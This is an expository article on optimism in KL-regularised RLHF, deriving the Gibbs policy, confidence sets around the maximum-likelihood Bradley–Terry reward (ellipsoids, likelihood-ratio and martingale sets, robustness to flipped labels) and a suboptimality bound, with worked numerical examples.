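# Optimism in KL-regularised reinforcement learning from human feedback: confidence sets around the maximum-likelihood reward and suboptimality bounds

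## What is being learned, and what does it mean to be optimistic?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions, asks people to compare pairs of its answers, fits a numerical reward to those comparisons, and then trains the model to give answers with higher reward. Most versions also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. These versions are called KL-regularised RLHF.

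The fitted reward comes from a finite number of comparisons, so it will be wrong somewhere, and the learning algorithm needs a rule for acting under that uncertainty. One such rule is optimism, which treats each response as if it were as good as the data still allow. Optimism is attractive because, under stated assumptions, theorists can prove a bound on how far the learned model falls short of the best one.

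### One prompt, two responses, one preference

Theorists usually study RLHF as a contextual bandit. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler picks one arm, sees what it pays, and learns nothing about the others. In the contextual version, the gambler first sees information that bears on which arm is best. For a language model, the context is a prompt x, the arms are all the responses a that the model could write, and a policy π(a | x) gives the probability of each response to each prompt. Prompts arrive independently, so a response to one has no effect on the next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this setup as a simplification of full reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. Each whole response counts as one action, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ possible actions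 even if responses are only ten tokens long.

In RLHF, the learner observes preferences instead of the rewards it would see in an ordinary bandit. It shows a person two responses to the same prompt, a¹ and a², and receives a single bit y, equal to 1 if the person prefers a¹ and 0 otherwise, with no score or explanation. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. Developers accept this limited feedback because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one.

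To get from such bits to a reward, most of this theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a true reward r\*(x, a) that nobody observes, and

P(a¹ preferred to a² | x) = σ(r\*(x, a¹) − r\*(x, a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the rewards. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Many papers scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which amounts to assuming that people prefer the worst possible response to the best at least about 27 per cent of the time.

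The model is also restrictive because log-odds add up. If people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and B to C 60 per cent of the time, they must prefer A to C 69 per cent of the time. This rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) also analyse a general preference model that has no underlying reward and permits such cycles.

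The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so a learner cannot estimate absolute rewards from preferences, as *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) points out.

The cleanest bounds need a reward with a simple shape. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, take it to be linear:

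r_θ(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, with ‖φ(x, a)‖ ≤ 1 and ‖θ‖ ≤ B.

The feature vector φ(x, a) is a known list of d numbers describing the prompt and response together, and θ is an unknown list of d weights. For a language model, φ would be the internal representation that a pretrained network computes for the text, and d is then large: Liu and colleagues list 768 for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Learning the reward becomes logistic regression on feature differences. The maximum-likelihood reward is the θ, among those with ‖θ‖ ≤ B, that maximises

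Σᵢ log σ(⟨θ, φ(xᵢ, preferred response) − φ(xᵢ, other response)⟩).

Fixed features are an idealisation. Developers normally train the whole network on the comparisons, representation included.

The bound B matters because lopsided preferences carry little information. Where one response already wins 99 times in 100, even a large change in its reward barely changes what the learner sees. Xiong and colleagues measure this with γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of B. It equals 0.20 at B = 1 and 0.0066 at B = 5. (The two norm bounds on their own would allow differences up to 2B, so this γ presumes a somewhat narrower range.)

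### The penalised objective

Maximising the reward alone is a poor goal for a language model. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a model that maximises a reward for safety and so tends to decline every question. The fitted reward also contains errors, and optimising it hard pushes the model towards responses whose reward is overestimated, such as strings of pleasing but irrelevant words.

So the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which it learns to imitate written demonstrations. The KL-regularised value of a policy π is

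J(π) = E[r\*(x, a)] − (1/η) E[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))].

The KL term is the average of log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) over responses drawn from π. The penalty gets weaker as the parameter η > 0 increases.

The best policy for this objective has a closed form, and finding it takes a few lines. Fix a prompt and a reward r, and define

π_r(a) = π_ref(a) exp(η r(a)) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(η r)]

is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

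r(a) = (1/η) log Z + (1/η) log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)).

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. For any policy π,

E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum lies at π = π_r and its value is (1/η) log E_ref[exp(η r)]. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) state this maximiser and maximum value as a standard lemma in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*.

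The maximiser π_r is the Gibbs policy for r. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and then rescales. If rewards are finite, it gives positive probability to exactly the responses that π_ref can produce. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, because the constant cancels against the normalising constant Z, so the learner does not need to know the absolute level of the rewards.

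If a prompt has two responses with true rewards 0.8 and 0.3, and the reference policy picks each half of the time, then the Gibbs policy picks the better response with probability σ(0.5η).

| | η = 1 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better response under the optimal policy | 0.622 | 0.993 |
| Its expected reward | 0.611 | 0.797 |
| Its penalty, KL/η | 0.030 | 0.065 |
| Its value J | 0.581 | 0.731 |
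| J of the reference policy | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| J of always giving the better response | 0.107 | 0.731 |

At η = 1 the optimal policy gives the worse response 38 per cent of the time. As the last row shows, always giving the better response would incur such a large penalty that the unchanged reference policy would score higher. At η = 10 the optimal policy is nearly deterministic, and making it fully deterministic would lower the objective by only 0.0007. Xiong and colleagues set the penalty weight to 0.1 in their language-model experiments, which corresponds to η = 10. The policy depends on η only through the product η × reward, so this value means little without the scale of the rewards.

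### Gap, regret and sample complexity

Let π\* be the Gibbs policy for the true reward. It is the benchmark because it achieves the best trade-off between reward and penalty. The suboptimality gap of a learned policy π̂ is J(π\*) − J(π̂), which by the identity above equals (1/η) KL(π̂ ‖ π\*), averaged over prompts. In the example, the reference policy has a gap of 0.031 at η = 1 and 0.181 at η = 10.

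A learner that repeatedly asks for comparisons uses a sequence of policies π₁, …, π_T, and its regret is the sum of their gaps, Σₜ (J(π\*) − J(πₜ)). Each round needs two responses, so the definition of regret must specify which policies count. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues count only the policy behind the first response. Xiong and colleagues define that version and also one that averages over both policies. If only the first policy counts, an algorithm can choose the second response purely to gain information without adding to its regret, even if the person reading it gets a bad answer.

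Sample complexity is the number of comparisons a learner needs before it can output a policy with a gap of at most ε. A bound on regret also gives a bound on sample complexity. If the regret after T rounds is at most R(T), a policy chosen uniformly at random from the T policies has an expected gap of at most R(T)/T, so it suffices to run the algorithm until R(T)/T falls to ε. Zhao and colleagues use this step to turn a regret of c log T into roughly c/ε samples, ignoring logarithms. A regret of c√T would give c²/ε². With c = 10 and ε = 0.01, the first requires about 9,100 samples, including the logarithm, and the second requires a million. This difference is why so much of the recent work concerns whether the KL penalty permits the logarithmic rate. In practice, a developer is unlikely to choose the final model at random, and the online algorithm of Xiong and colleagues instead picks the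 best of the T policies on a validation set.

### Why a best guess may never correct itself

In the two-response example, the better response wins each comparison with probability 0.62, so it loses the first three about 5% of the time. If a learner then fits the reward and, with no penalty, always gives the response with the higher estimate, it will give the worse response from then on. If it also draws both responses in each pair from this policy, every pair contains the same response twice. These comparisons carry no information about the better response, so its low estimate never changes.

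A learner that overrates a response will use it, people will compare it with something better, and the estimate will fall. The case for optimism is that erring high is safer than erring low, because acting on a high estimate generates the data that test it.

The KL penalty reduces the problem, since a Gibbs policy never drops a response altogether, but by how much depends on η. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the learner estimates those rewards the wrong way round. The Gibbs policy still gives the better response 27 per cent of the time at η = 1, but only about once in 22,000 draws at η = 10. Real reference policies are also far from uniform. Under a strong penalty, a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples will stay rare in the data however good it is, although the optimal policy will rarely produce it either.

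### Optimism, pessimism and greedy sampling

An optimistic learner acts on the highest reward in a confidence set, a region around the maximum-likelihood reward that contains the true reward with high probability. The usual implementation adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response, large where the learner has little relevant data, and uses the Gibbs policy for the sum. Zhao and colleagues do this for numerical rewards in an algorithm called KL-UCB, with a bonus large enough that, with high probability, the sum is above the true reward everywhere.

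*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) contains a version for comparisons. In each round the learner draws a¹ from its current policy and a² from the previous round's policy. It observes the preference, refits the reward by maximum likelihood to all the comparisons so far, adds the bonus, and adopts the policy that is optimal for the resulting reward. Xiong and colleagues instead explore with a second policy, the enhancer. Their main policy uses the maximum-likelihood reward without a bonus, while the enhancer favours responses whose comparison with the main policy's responses is most uncertain. A constraint keeps the enhancer from diverging further, in KL divergence, than the expected information justifies.

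The bonus comes from upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms for bandits. In the version Auer and colleagues analysed in 2002, the learner scores each arm by its average payoff plus √(2 log t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times it has tried that arm, and plays the arm with the highest score. After 1,000 rounds, an arm with 10 tries gets a bonus of 1.18 and an arm with 500 tries gets 0.17. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues improved the approach in 2011 for linear rewards, where one arm's payoff also gives information about arms with similar features. The bounds for RLHF need to share information across responses in this way, because a language model will almost never write the same long response twice and counting tries would not work.

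Optimism can also vary in degree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an optimistic effective reward, (1/η) log E[exp(η r)], from a probability distribution over each response's possible rewards. This effective reward is never below the mean. A response with equal chances of a reward of 0 or 1 has a mean reward of 0.5, but its effective reward is 0.62 at η = 1 and 0.93 at η = 10, so optimism increases as the KL penalty weakens.

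A pessimistic learner acts on the lowest plausible reward. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset because the learner gets no new comparisons that could correct an overestimated reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) formulates pessimism as a max-min problem, in which the policy maximises the worst-case reward over a confidence set around the maximum-likelihood estimate. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), which concerns numerical rewards, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each action's average observed reward and then uses the Gibbs policy for the reduced rewards.

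Greedy sampling fits the reward by maximum likelihood and draws responses from the Gibbs policy for that reward, with no bonus or deduction. It is called greedy because it uses the estimate unadjusted, but the policy itself is still random. In the online algorithm of Wu and colleagues, the second response of each pair comes from the reference policy, which avoids comparing one favoured response with itself. They note that acting on raw estimates is typically undesirable in ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning, then prove that it suffices under the KL penalty.

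### Notation in the main papers

The papers define η differently, and confusing the definitions can invert a bound's dependence on η. Xiong and colleagues multiply the KL term by η, so an η close to zero lets the policy move far from the reference to increase reward. Wang and colleagues divide the KL term by η, so an η close to zero keeps the policy near the reference. Converting from the first convention to the second replaces η with 1/η, so the term −η KL(π\* ‖ π̂) in a theorem of Xiong and colleagues becomes −(1/η) KL(π\* ‖ π̂), and their Gibbs factor exp(r/η) becomes exp(ηr).

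| Work | Weight on the KL term | To get KL divided by η | Reference policy | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | η | replace η by 1/η | π₀ | π_ref is a policy for collecting comparisons, usually equal to π₀; β multiplies the uncertainty term |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1/η | no change | π_ref | β_T sets the size of the confidence set |
| Wu and colleagues | 1/η | no change | π₀ | R\* is the true reward |
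| Wang and colleagues | 1/η | no change | π_ref | R\* is the true reward |
| Liu and colleagues | τ | replace τ by 1/η | π_ref | η is the vector of reward weights, here θ |
| *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* | β | replace β by 1/η | π₀ | β has nothing to do with a confidence set |

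## How is a confidence set drawn around the maximum-likelihood reward?

An optimistic learner needs a range around its estimated reward as well as the estimate. Suppose people compare the same two responses to one prompt 100 times and prefer the first response 70 times. If u is the difference between the two rewards, the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is

70 log σ(u) + 30 log σ(−u).

The log-likelihood of the reward difference u peaks where σ(u) = 0.7, so the estimated difference is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. The second derivative at the peak is −100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = −21. The usual large-sample approximation then gives a standard error of 1/√21 = 0.22 and a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 1.27, or win rates between 60% and 78%. Keeping every u whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum instead gives an interval from 0.43 to 1.29.

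Both methods extend to rewards with many features. Using the curvature at the peak gives an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood reward, and keeping every reward whose log-likelihood is within a fixed amount of the maximum gives a likelihood-ratio set. The hard part is proving that these sets contain the true reward when there are d features and the learner has chosen the comparisons itself.

### The likelihood depends only on differences

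For the i-th comparison, let zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, aᵢ¹) − φ(xᵢ, aᵢ²) be the difference between the two feature vectors. The negative log-likelihood of n comparisons is

Lₙ(θ) = −∑ᵢ [yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−⟨θ, zᵢ⟩)],

and the maximum-likelihood reward θ̂ minimises it over ‖θ‖ ≤ B. The function is convex, so standard software finds the minimum easily.

The likelihood depends on the weights θ only through the products ⟨θ, zᵢ⟩. If a vector v is orthogonal to every zᵢ, then θ and θ + v fit the data equally well, however many comparisons there are. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them gives information only about the second weight. Comparisons also give no information about the weight of a feature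 that describes only the prompt, because the feature is the same for both responses and cancels in the difference.

Suppose instead that there is one prompt and each response has its own weight. The comparisons then form a graph, with an edge between any two responses that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, the data can determine all the rewards up to a common additive constant, which Zhu and colleagues remove by requiring the weights to sum to zero. If the graph has two disconnected pieces, more comparisons within each piece cannot determine how the rewards in one compare with those in the other.

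The matrix that records how much the learner knows must therefore use feature differences:

Σₙ = λI + ∑ᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The small number λ > 0, called the ridge, makes the matrix invertible. For a vector v, write ‖v‖_Σₙ = √(vᵀΣₙv). Then

‖θ − θ̂‖²_Σₙ = ∑ᵢ (⟨θ, zᵢ⟩ − ⟨θ̂, zᵢ⟩)² + λ‖θ − θ̂‖².

Apart from the ridge term, this is the total squared disagreement between two rewards on the pairs that people have compared. A matrix built from the features φ themselves would be invertible in the two-response example, which would wrongly imply that the learner has information about the first weight.

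The confidence set consists of all θ in the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ B that satisfy ‖θ − θ̂‖_Σₙ ≤ βₙ. The next step is to find a radius βₙ large enough that the set contains the true weights θ\* with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Proving the ellipsoid

We assume for now that all n pairs were fixed before any labels were collected. The proof, which follows Zhu and colleagues with slightly different constants, combines a lower bound on the curvature of Lₙ with an upper bound on the noise in its gradient.

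The second derivative of the logistic loss at a reward difference u is σ′(u) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)), whichever response the person preferred. By definition γ is the smallest value this takes over the allowed differences. Let Δ = θ̂ − θ\* be the error. A Taylor expansion around θ\* gives

Lₙ(θ̂) − Lₙ(θ\*) ≥ ⟨∇Lₙ(θ\*), Δ⟩ + (γ/2) ∑ᵢ ⟨Δ, zᵢ⟩².

The left side is at most zero because θ̂ minimises Lₙ. So

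(γ/2) ∑ᵢ ⟨Δ, zᵢ⟩² ≤ ⟨g, Δ⟩, where g = −∇Lₙ(θ\*) = ∑ᵢ εᵢzᵢ and εᵢ = yᵢ − σ(⟨θ\*, zᵢ⟩).

Each εᵢ is the gap between a label and its true probability. It has mean zero and lies between −1 and 1, so g is pure noise. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ⟨g, Δ⟩ ≤ ‖g‖_Σₙ⁻¹ ‖Δ‖_Σₙ, where the inverse matrix scales the noise in each direction down by the amount of data there. A yes-or-no label has variance at most 1/4, so the expected value of ‖g‖²_Σₙ⁻¹ is at most d/4, however large n is. A Bernstein-type inequality for sums of this kind then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

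‖g‖²_Σₙ⁻¹ ≤ ¼ (d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)).

To finish, add the ridge. Two vectors in a ball of radius B are at most 2B apart, so (γ/2)λ‖Δ‖² ≤ 2γλB². Adding this to the inequality above gives

(γ/2)‖Δ‖²_Σₙ ≤ ‖g‖_Σₙ⁻¹ ‖Δ‖_Σₙ + 2γλB².

This is a quadratic inequality in ‖Δ‖_Σₙ, and solving it gives ‖Δ‖_Σₙ ≤ βₙ with

βₙ = (1/γ) √(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ)) + 2B√λ.

The radius is therefore of order √(d + log(1/δ))/γ, plus a ridge term. This radius does not depend on n, and the set shrinks because Σₙ grows. In a direction with no data, Σₙ contains only the ridge and the ellipsoid extends at least 2B from its centre, so it adds nothing to the assumption that ‖θ‖ ≤ B.

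Zhu and colleagues state the result with a matrix averaged over the comparisons, Σ_D = (1/n) ∑ᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ. If ‖φ‖ ≤ L, their Lemma 3.1 gives, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_(Σ_D + λI) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²), with γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)).

They leave the constant C unspecified. Because they divide by n, their radius shrinks like 1/√n, and their λ corresponds to λ/n in the notation above. Multiplying both sides by √n gives the same orders as before. They use the set for pessimism on fixed datasets, but its construction does not favour pessimism over optimism.

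The norm bounds allow reward differences up to 2LB. The paper's lemma sets γ to the slope at LB, while the proof in its appendix uses the slope at 2LB. The proof's value is always safe, but the lemma's is correct only if the differences stay within LB. With L = 1 and B = 5, γ is 0.0066 at LB and 0.000045 at 2LB, so the safe value makes the radius about 146 times larger. Anyone comparing the constants in two papers has to check which bound each one uses.

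### One feature explored and one not

The opening example had a single reward difference to learn. Now suppose responses have two features, how directly they answer the question and whether they include a table. In 100 comparisons between responses that differ only by one unit of directness, people prefer the more direct response 70 times. In four comparisons between responses that differ only in whether they include a table, people prefer the response with the table three times.

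Without the ridge term, Σₙ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. The estimated weights are 0.85 for directness and 1.10 for tables. The large-sample approximation, which is crude for four labels, gives a joint 95% region that is an ellipse running from 0.31 to 1.38 for directness and from −1.7 to 3.9 for tables. We can be fairly sure that people like direct answers, but they might dislike tables or like them even more than directness.

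For any new pair with feature difference z, the rewards in the ellipsoid put the reward difference between

⟨θ̂, z⟩ − βₙ‖z‖_Σₙ⁻¹ and ⟨θ̂, z⟩ + βₙ‖z‖_Σₙ⁻¹.

So ‖z‖_Σₙ⁻¹ measures how uncertain the learner is about the pair. It is 0.1 for a difference in directness and 0.5 for a difference in tables. Another 900 comparisons of responses that differ in directness would reduce the 0.1 to about 0.03 and leave the 0.5 unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner interested only in exploring would next compare the pair with the largest value.

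When two features always vary together, the data can't determine their separate weights. If every response with a table is also one unit more direct, for example, every z is a multiple of (1, 1). The data then determine only the sum of the two weights, and the ellipse stretches along the direction (1, −1) until it reaches the limit on ‖θ‖. The learner can predict preferences accurately for pairs like those it has seen, but it can't predict how people would judge an indirect answer with a table.

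### When the learner chooses its own comparisons

The proof above assumes that the pairs are fixed before the labels arrive. An online learner picks its next pair after seeing earlier labels, and this breaks the proof in two ways.

The noise terms εᵢ are no longer independent given the pairs, because the choice of later pairs depends on earlier labels. For example, a learner may drop a response after a few early losses. The inequality for ‖g‖ does not cover dependent noise.

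The learner also uses the confidence set after every comparison, so all the sets need to contain θ\* at once. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't guarantee this. If someone recomputes it after every observation forever, it is certain to exclude the true value at some point, by the law of the iterated logarithm.

Lee, Yun and Jun (2024), in *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits*, prove a likelihood-ratio set that avoids both problems. Take any fixed candidate θ and follow the ratio

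Mₙ(θ) = exp(Lₙ(θ\*) − Lₙ(θ)),

which is the likelihood of the data under θ divided by their likelihood under the truth. Each new comparison multiplies this ratio by some factor. If the true probability of a win is 0.62 and the candidate puts it at 0.70, the factor is 0.70/0.62 = 1.13 after a win and 0.30/0.38 = 0.79 after a loss. Its expected value is 0.62 × 1.13 + 0.38 × 0.79 = 1. The average is exactly 1 for every candidate and every pair, so it makes no difference how the learner chose the pair. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is a martingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that a non-negative martingale starting at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

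The same holds for the average of Mₙ(θ) over candidates drawn uniformly from the ball ‖θ‖ ≤ B. So with probability at least 1 − δ, this average stays below 1/δ at every n. The maximum-likelihood θ̂ cannot serve as the candidate directly, because it depends on the data, but candidates near it fit nearly as well. Shrink the whole ball towards θ̂ by a factor c. The shrunken ball takes up a fraction c^d of the original volume, and each of its points lies within 2Bc of θ̂. If Gₙ is the steepest slope of Lₙ, the loss at such a point exceeds Lₙ(θ̂) by at most 2BcGₙ. Therefore

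c^d exp(Lₙ(θ\*) − Lₙ(θ̂) − 2BcGₙ) ≤ 1/δ.

Taking logarithms and setting c = d/(2BGₙ), which is at most 1 once there are enough data, gives

Lₙ(θ\*) − Lₙ(θ̂) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(2eBGₙ/d), for all n at once.

This is the depth cut from the opening example, with 1.92 replaced by a number that grows like d log n. Lee and colleagues get the same bound from a more general inequality. Their improvement for yes-or-no labels is that B affects the depth only inside a logarithm, whereas the best earlier result of this type multiplied log(1/δ) by B.

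A likelihood-ratio set is awkward to work with, because finding the highest reward in it for each response means solving a separate optimisation problem. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, enclose it in an ellipsoid. They expand Lₙ around θ̂ instead of θ\*. Since θ̂ minimises Lₙ over the ball, the gradient term there cannot be negative, and

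Lₙ(θ\*) − Lₙ(θ̂) ≥ (γ/2) ∑ᵢ ⟨θ\* − θ̂, zᵢ⟩².

With ‖φ‖ ≤ 1 the slope Gₙ is at most 2n, and combining the last two results gives, for all n with 4Bn ≥ d,

‖θ\* − θ̂‖²_Σₙ ≤ (2/γ) [log(1/δ) + d log(4eBn/d)] + 4λB².

The published lemma has 1/γ instead of the 2/γ used here. Its proof seems to omit a factor of ½ from the remainder term of the Taylor expansion, which changes the bound's constant but not its order.

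More importantly, this radius is proportional to 1/√γ, whereas the earlier one was proportional to 1/γ. At γ = 0.0066 these factors are 12 and 150. The earlier proof combined the worst case for curvature with the worst case for noise, which never occur together in logistic data. The variance of a label equals σ′(u), which is also the curvature of the loss, so labels are nearly certain where the loss is flat. The martingale proof uses the likelihood itself, in which noise and curvature are already matched.

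The remaining factor of 1/√γ comes from replacing the true curvature with its minimum. Lee and colleagues also derive an ellipsoid that avoids γ by measuring distance with the curvature at θ̂, but its squared radius grows in proportion to 1 + B. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prefer Σₙ because updating it after each comparison takes little computation. They also note that in earlier work with curvature-based sets, the 1/√γ factor reappeared in the regret bound.

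The table compares the constructions for the pair with 70 wins in 100. It assumes a single feature that differs by 1 between the responses, reward differences of at most 2 (so γ = 0.105), δ = 0.05 and no ridge. The last column shows how many comparisons each method needs to rule out equal rewards at the same 70 per cent win rate.

| Construction | Range for the reward difference | Covers adaptive data at all times? | Comparisons needed to exclude zero |
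|---|---|---|---|
| Large-sample approximation | 0.42 to 1.27 | No | about 25 |
| Log-likelihood within 1.92 of its maximum | 0.43 to 1.29 | No | about 25 |
| Likelihood-ratio set of Lee and colleagues | −0.08 to 1.91 | Yes | about 125 |
| Ellipsoid of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, using 2/γ | −0.53 to 2 | Yes | about 300 |
| Ellipsoid with radius proportional to 1/γ | −2 to 2 | No | about 1,300 |

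Even when the response has won 70 per cent of 100 comparisons, the first of the proved ellipsoids rules out nothing. Theorists mostly care about how these sets shrink as n and d grow, and a loose constant does no harm there. A developer who used the proved radius in a real system would explore far more than necessary.

### Rewards that are not linear

The ellipsoid relies on the reward being linear in fixed features, which is an idealisation for language models. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth non-linear rewards, but their bound then has an extra term that does not vanish as n grows, and they leave its removal as an open problem.

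Another approach drops the geometry. Suppose the learner considers a finite class of N reward functions that includes the true one, as Wu and colleagues assume. For each reward r in the class, let

Dᵢ(r) = [r(xᵢ, aᵢ¹) − r(xᵢ, aᵢ²)] − [r\*(xᵢ, aᵢ¹) − r\*(xᵢ, aᵢ²)]

be its error on the i-th pair. This time follow the square root of the likelihood ratio between r and r\*. If r gives a win probability p and the truth is q, the average factor per comparison is √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)), which is below 1 unless p = q. For logistic preferences it is at most exp(−γDᵢ(r)²/8). Dividing by the average factor at each step gives a martingale. Applying Ville's inequality to each of the N rewards, with failure probability δ/N, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every r in the class and every n,

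½ [log-likelihood of r − log-likelihood of r\*] + (γ/8) ∑ᵢ Dᵢ(r)² ≤ log(N/δ).

For the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ the bracket cannot be negative, so

∑ᵢ Dᵢ(r̂)² ≤ (8/γ) log(N/δ).

The confidence set contains every reward in the class whose summed squared difference from r̂, on the pairs compared so far, is within this limit. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the constant 8/γ is about 41. With 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs is then at most 0.26 for a million candidate rewards and at most 0.35 for a trillion. The constant 1/γ grows like e^B, where B is the reward range, which agrees with the factor e^B log(N/δ) in the sample sizes of *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*.

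For an infinite class, N becomes the number of rewards needed to approximate every member of the class to within a small error. For linear rewards, log N is roughly the feature dimension d times a logarithmic factor, so d appears again.

The set still constrains only differences in reward, so *Sharp Analysis* lets two rewards differ by a separate constant b(x) for each prompt before it measures how far apart they are. Wu and colleagues measure uncertainty about a new pair by how much any two rewards in the class can differ on it, relative to how much the same two rewards differ on past pairs. This measure plays the role that ‖z‖_Σₙ⁻¹ plays in the linear case.

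### When labels do not follow the model

All of these guarantees assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the learner receives them unaltered. If someone flips only five of the 100 labels in the opening example, raising the count to 75 wins, the estimate moves from 0.85 to 1.10, more than halfway to the edge of the 95% interval. A larger dataset makes this worse in one respect, because the interval narrows as n grows, while flipping the same fraction of labels still shifts the estimate by the same amount.

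Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, build a confidence ellipsoid that allows for up to C flipped labels. A flipped label does the most damage when z points in a poorly explored direction, so they give such comparisons less weight and cap the influence of each at a chosen level χ. The ellipsoid's radius has a ridge term, a noise term and an extra term χC for the flips, and the bound holds at all times for adaptively collected data.

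In simulations with two reward features and 6,000 comparisons, an adversary who knew the true reward chose which labels to flip. A confidence set that allowed for flipped labels contained the true weights throughout all ten runs at every level of corruption tested. A set that ignored flips contained them throughout eight of ten runs with 60 flipped labels and none with 80, which is 1.3 per cent of the data. However, this second set sometimes gave lower regret over the 6,000 rounds, because it was smaller and led to less exploration.

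## How does an optimistic choice bound the loss?

A confidence set limits how wrong the estimated reward can be, but it does not yet limit how bad the resulting policy can be. Suppose the learner simply uses π̂, the Gibbs policy for the maximum-likelihood reward. Write φ(π) for the average feature vector of a policy's responses, taken over prompts as well. Two lemmas of Xiong and colleagues then give the suboptimality gap as

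J(π\*) − J(π̂) = ⟨θ\* − θ̂, φ(π\*) − φ(π̂)⟩ − (1/η) KL(π\* ‖ π̂).

The term φ(π\*) is difficult to handle because the learner does not know π\* and cannot draw responses from it to ask people about, as it can with π̂. If the best policy relies on a kind of response that people have rarely compared, the error θ\* − θ̂ may be large in the direction of those responses' features. An optimistic choice leads to a bound that does not contain π\*.

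### The argument

In round t, let Cₜ be the confidence set, with centre θ̂ and radius βₜ. The learner chooses a policy πₜ and weights θₜ together, as the pair (π, θ) with θ in Cₜ that maximises

⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π_ref)⟩ − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The reference policy pays no penalty, so this is the amount by which π would improve on π_ref if θ were the true weights.

Suppose θ\* lies in Cₜ, which holds in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. Then (π\*, θ\*) was one of the available pairs, and the chosen pair scores at least as well:

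⟨θₜ, φ(πₜ) − φ(π_ref)⟩ − (1/η) KL(πₜ ‖ π_ref) ≥ J(π\*) − J(π_ref).

The true improvement of πₜ uses θ\* in place of θₜ:

⟨θ\*, φ(πₜ) − φ(π_ref)⟩ − (1/η) KL(πₜ ‖ π_ref) = J(πₜ) − J(π_ref).

Subtract this equation from the inequality above it. The KL term for πₜ appears in both and cancels, and so does J(π_ref), which leaves

J(π\*) − J(πₜ) ≤ ⟨θₜ − θ\*, φ(πₜ) − φ(π_ref)⟩.

The gap is therefore at most the amount by which the learner overestimated the improvement from its own policy. Both θₜ and θ\* lie within βₜ of θ̂, so they are at most 2βₜ apart, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

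J(π\*) − J(πₜ) ≤ 2βₜ ‖φ(πₜ) − φ(π_ref)‖_Σₜ⁻¹.

The learner can compute the right-hand side before it collects a single label in round t.

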